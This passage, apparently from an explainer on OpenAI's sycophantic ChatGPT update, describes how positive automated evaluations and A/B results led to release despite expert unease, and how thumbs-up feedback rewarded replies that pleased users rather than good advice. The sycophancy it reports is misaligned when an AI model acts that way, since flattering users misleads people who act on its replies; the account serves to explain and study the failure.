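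Testing before release did not prevent the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. In a shorter post on April 29, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users usually give a thumbs-up before acting on a reply, so it can show that the reply pleased them but not whether the advice turned out to be good.
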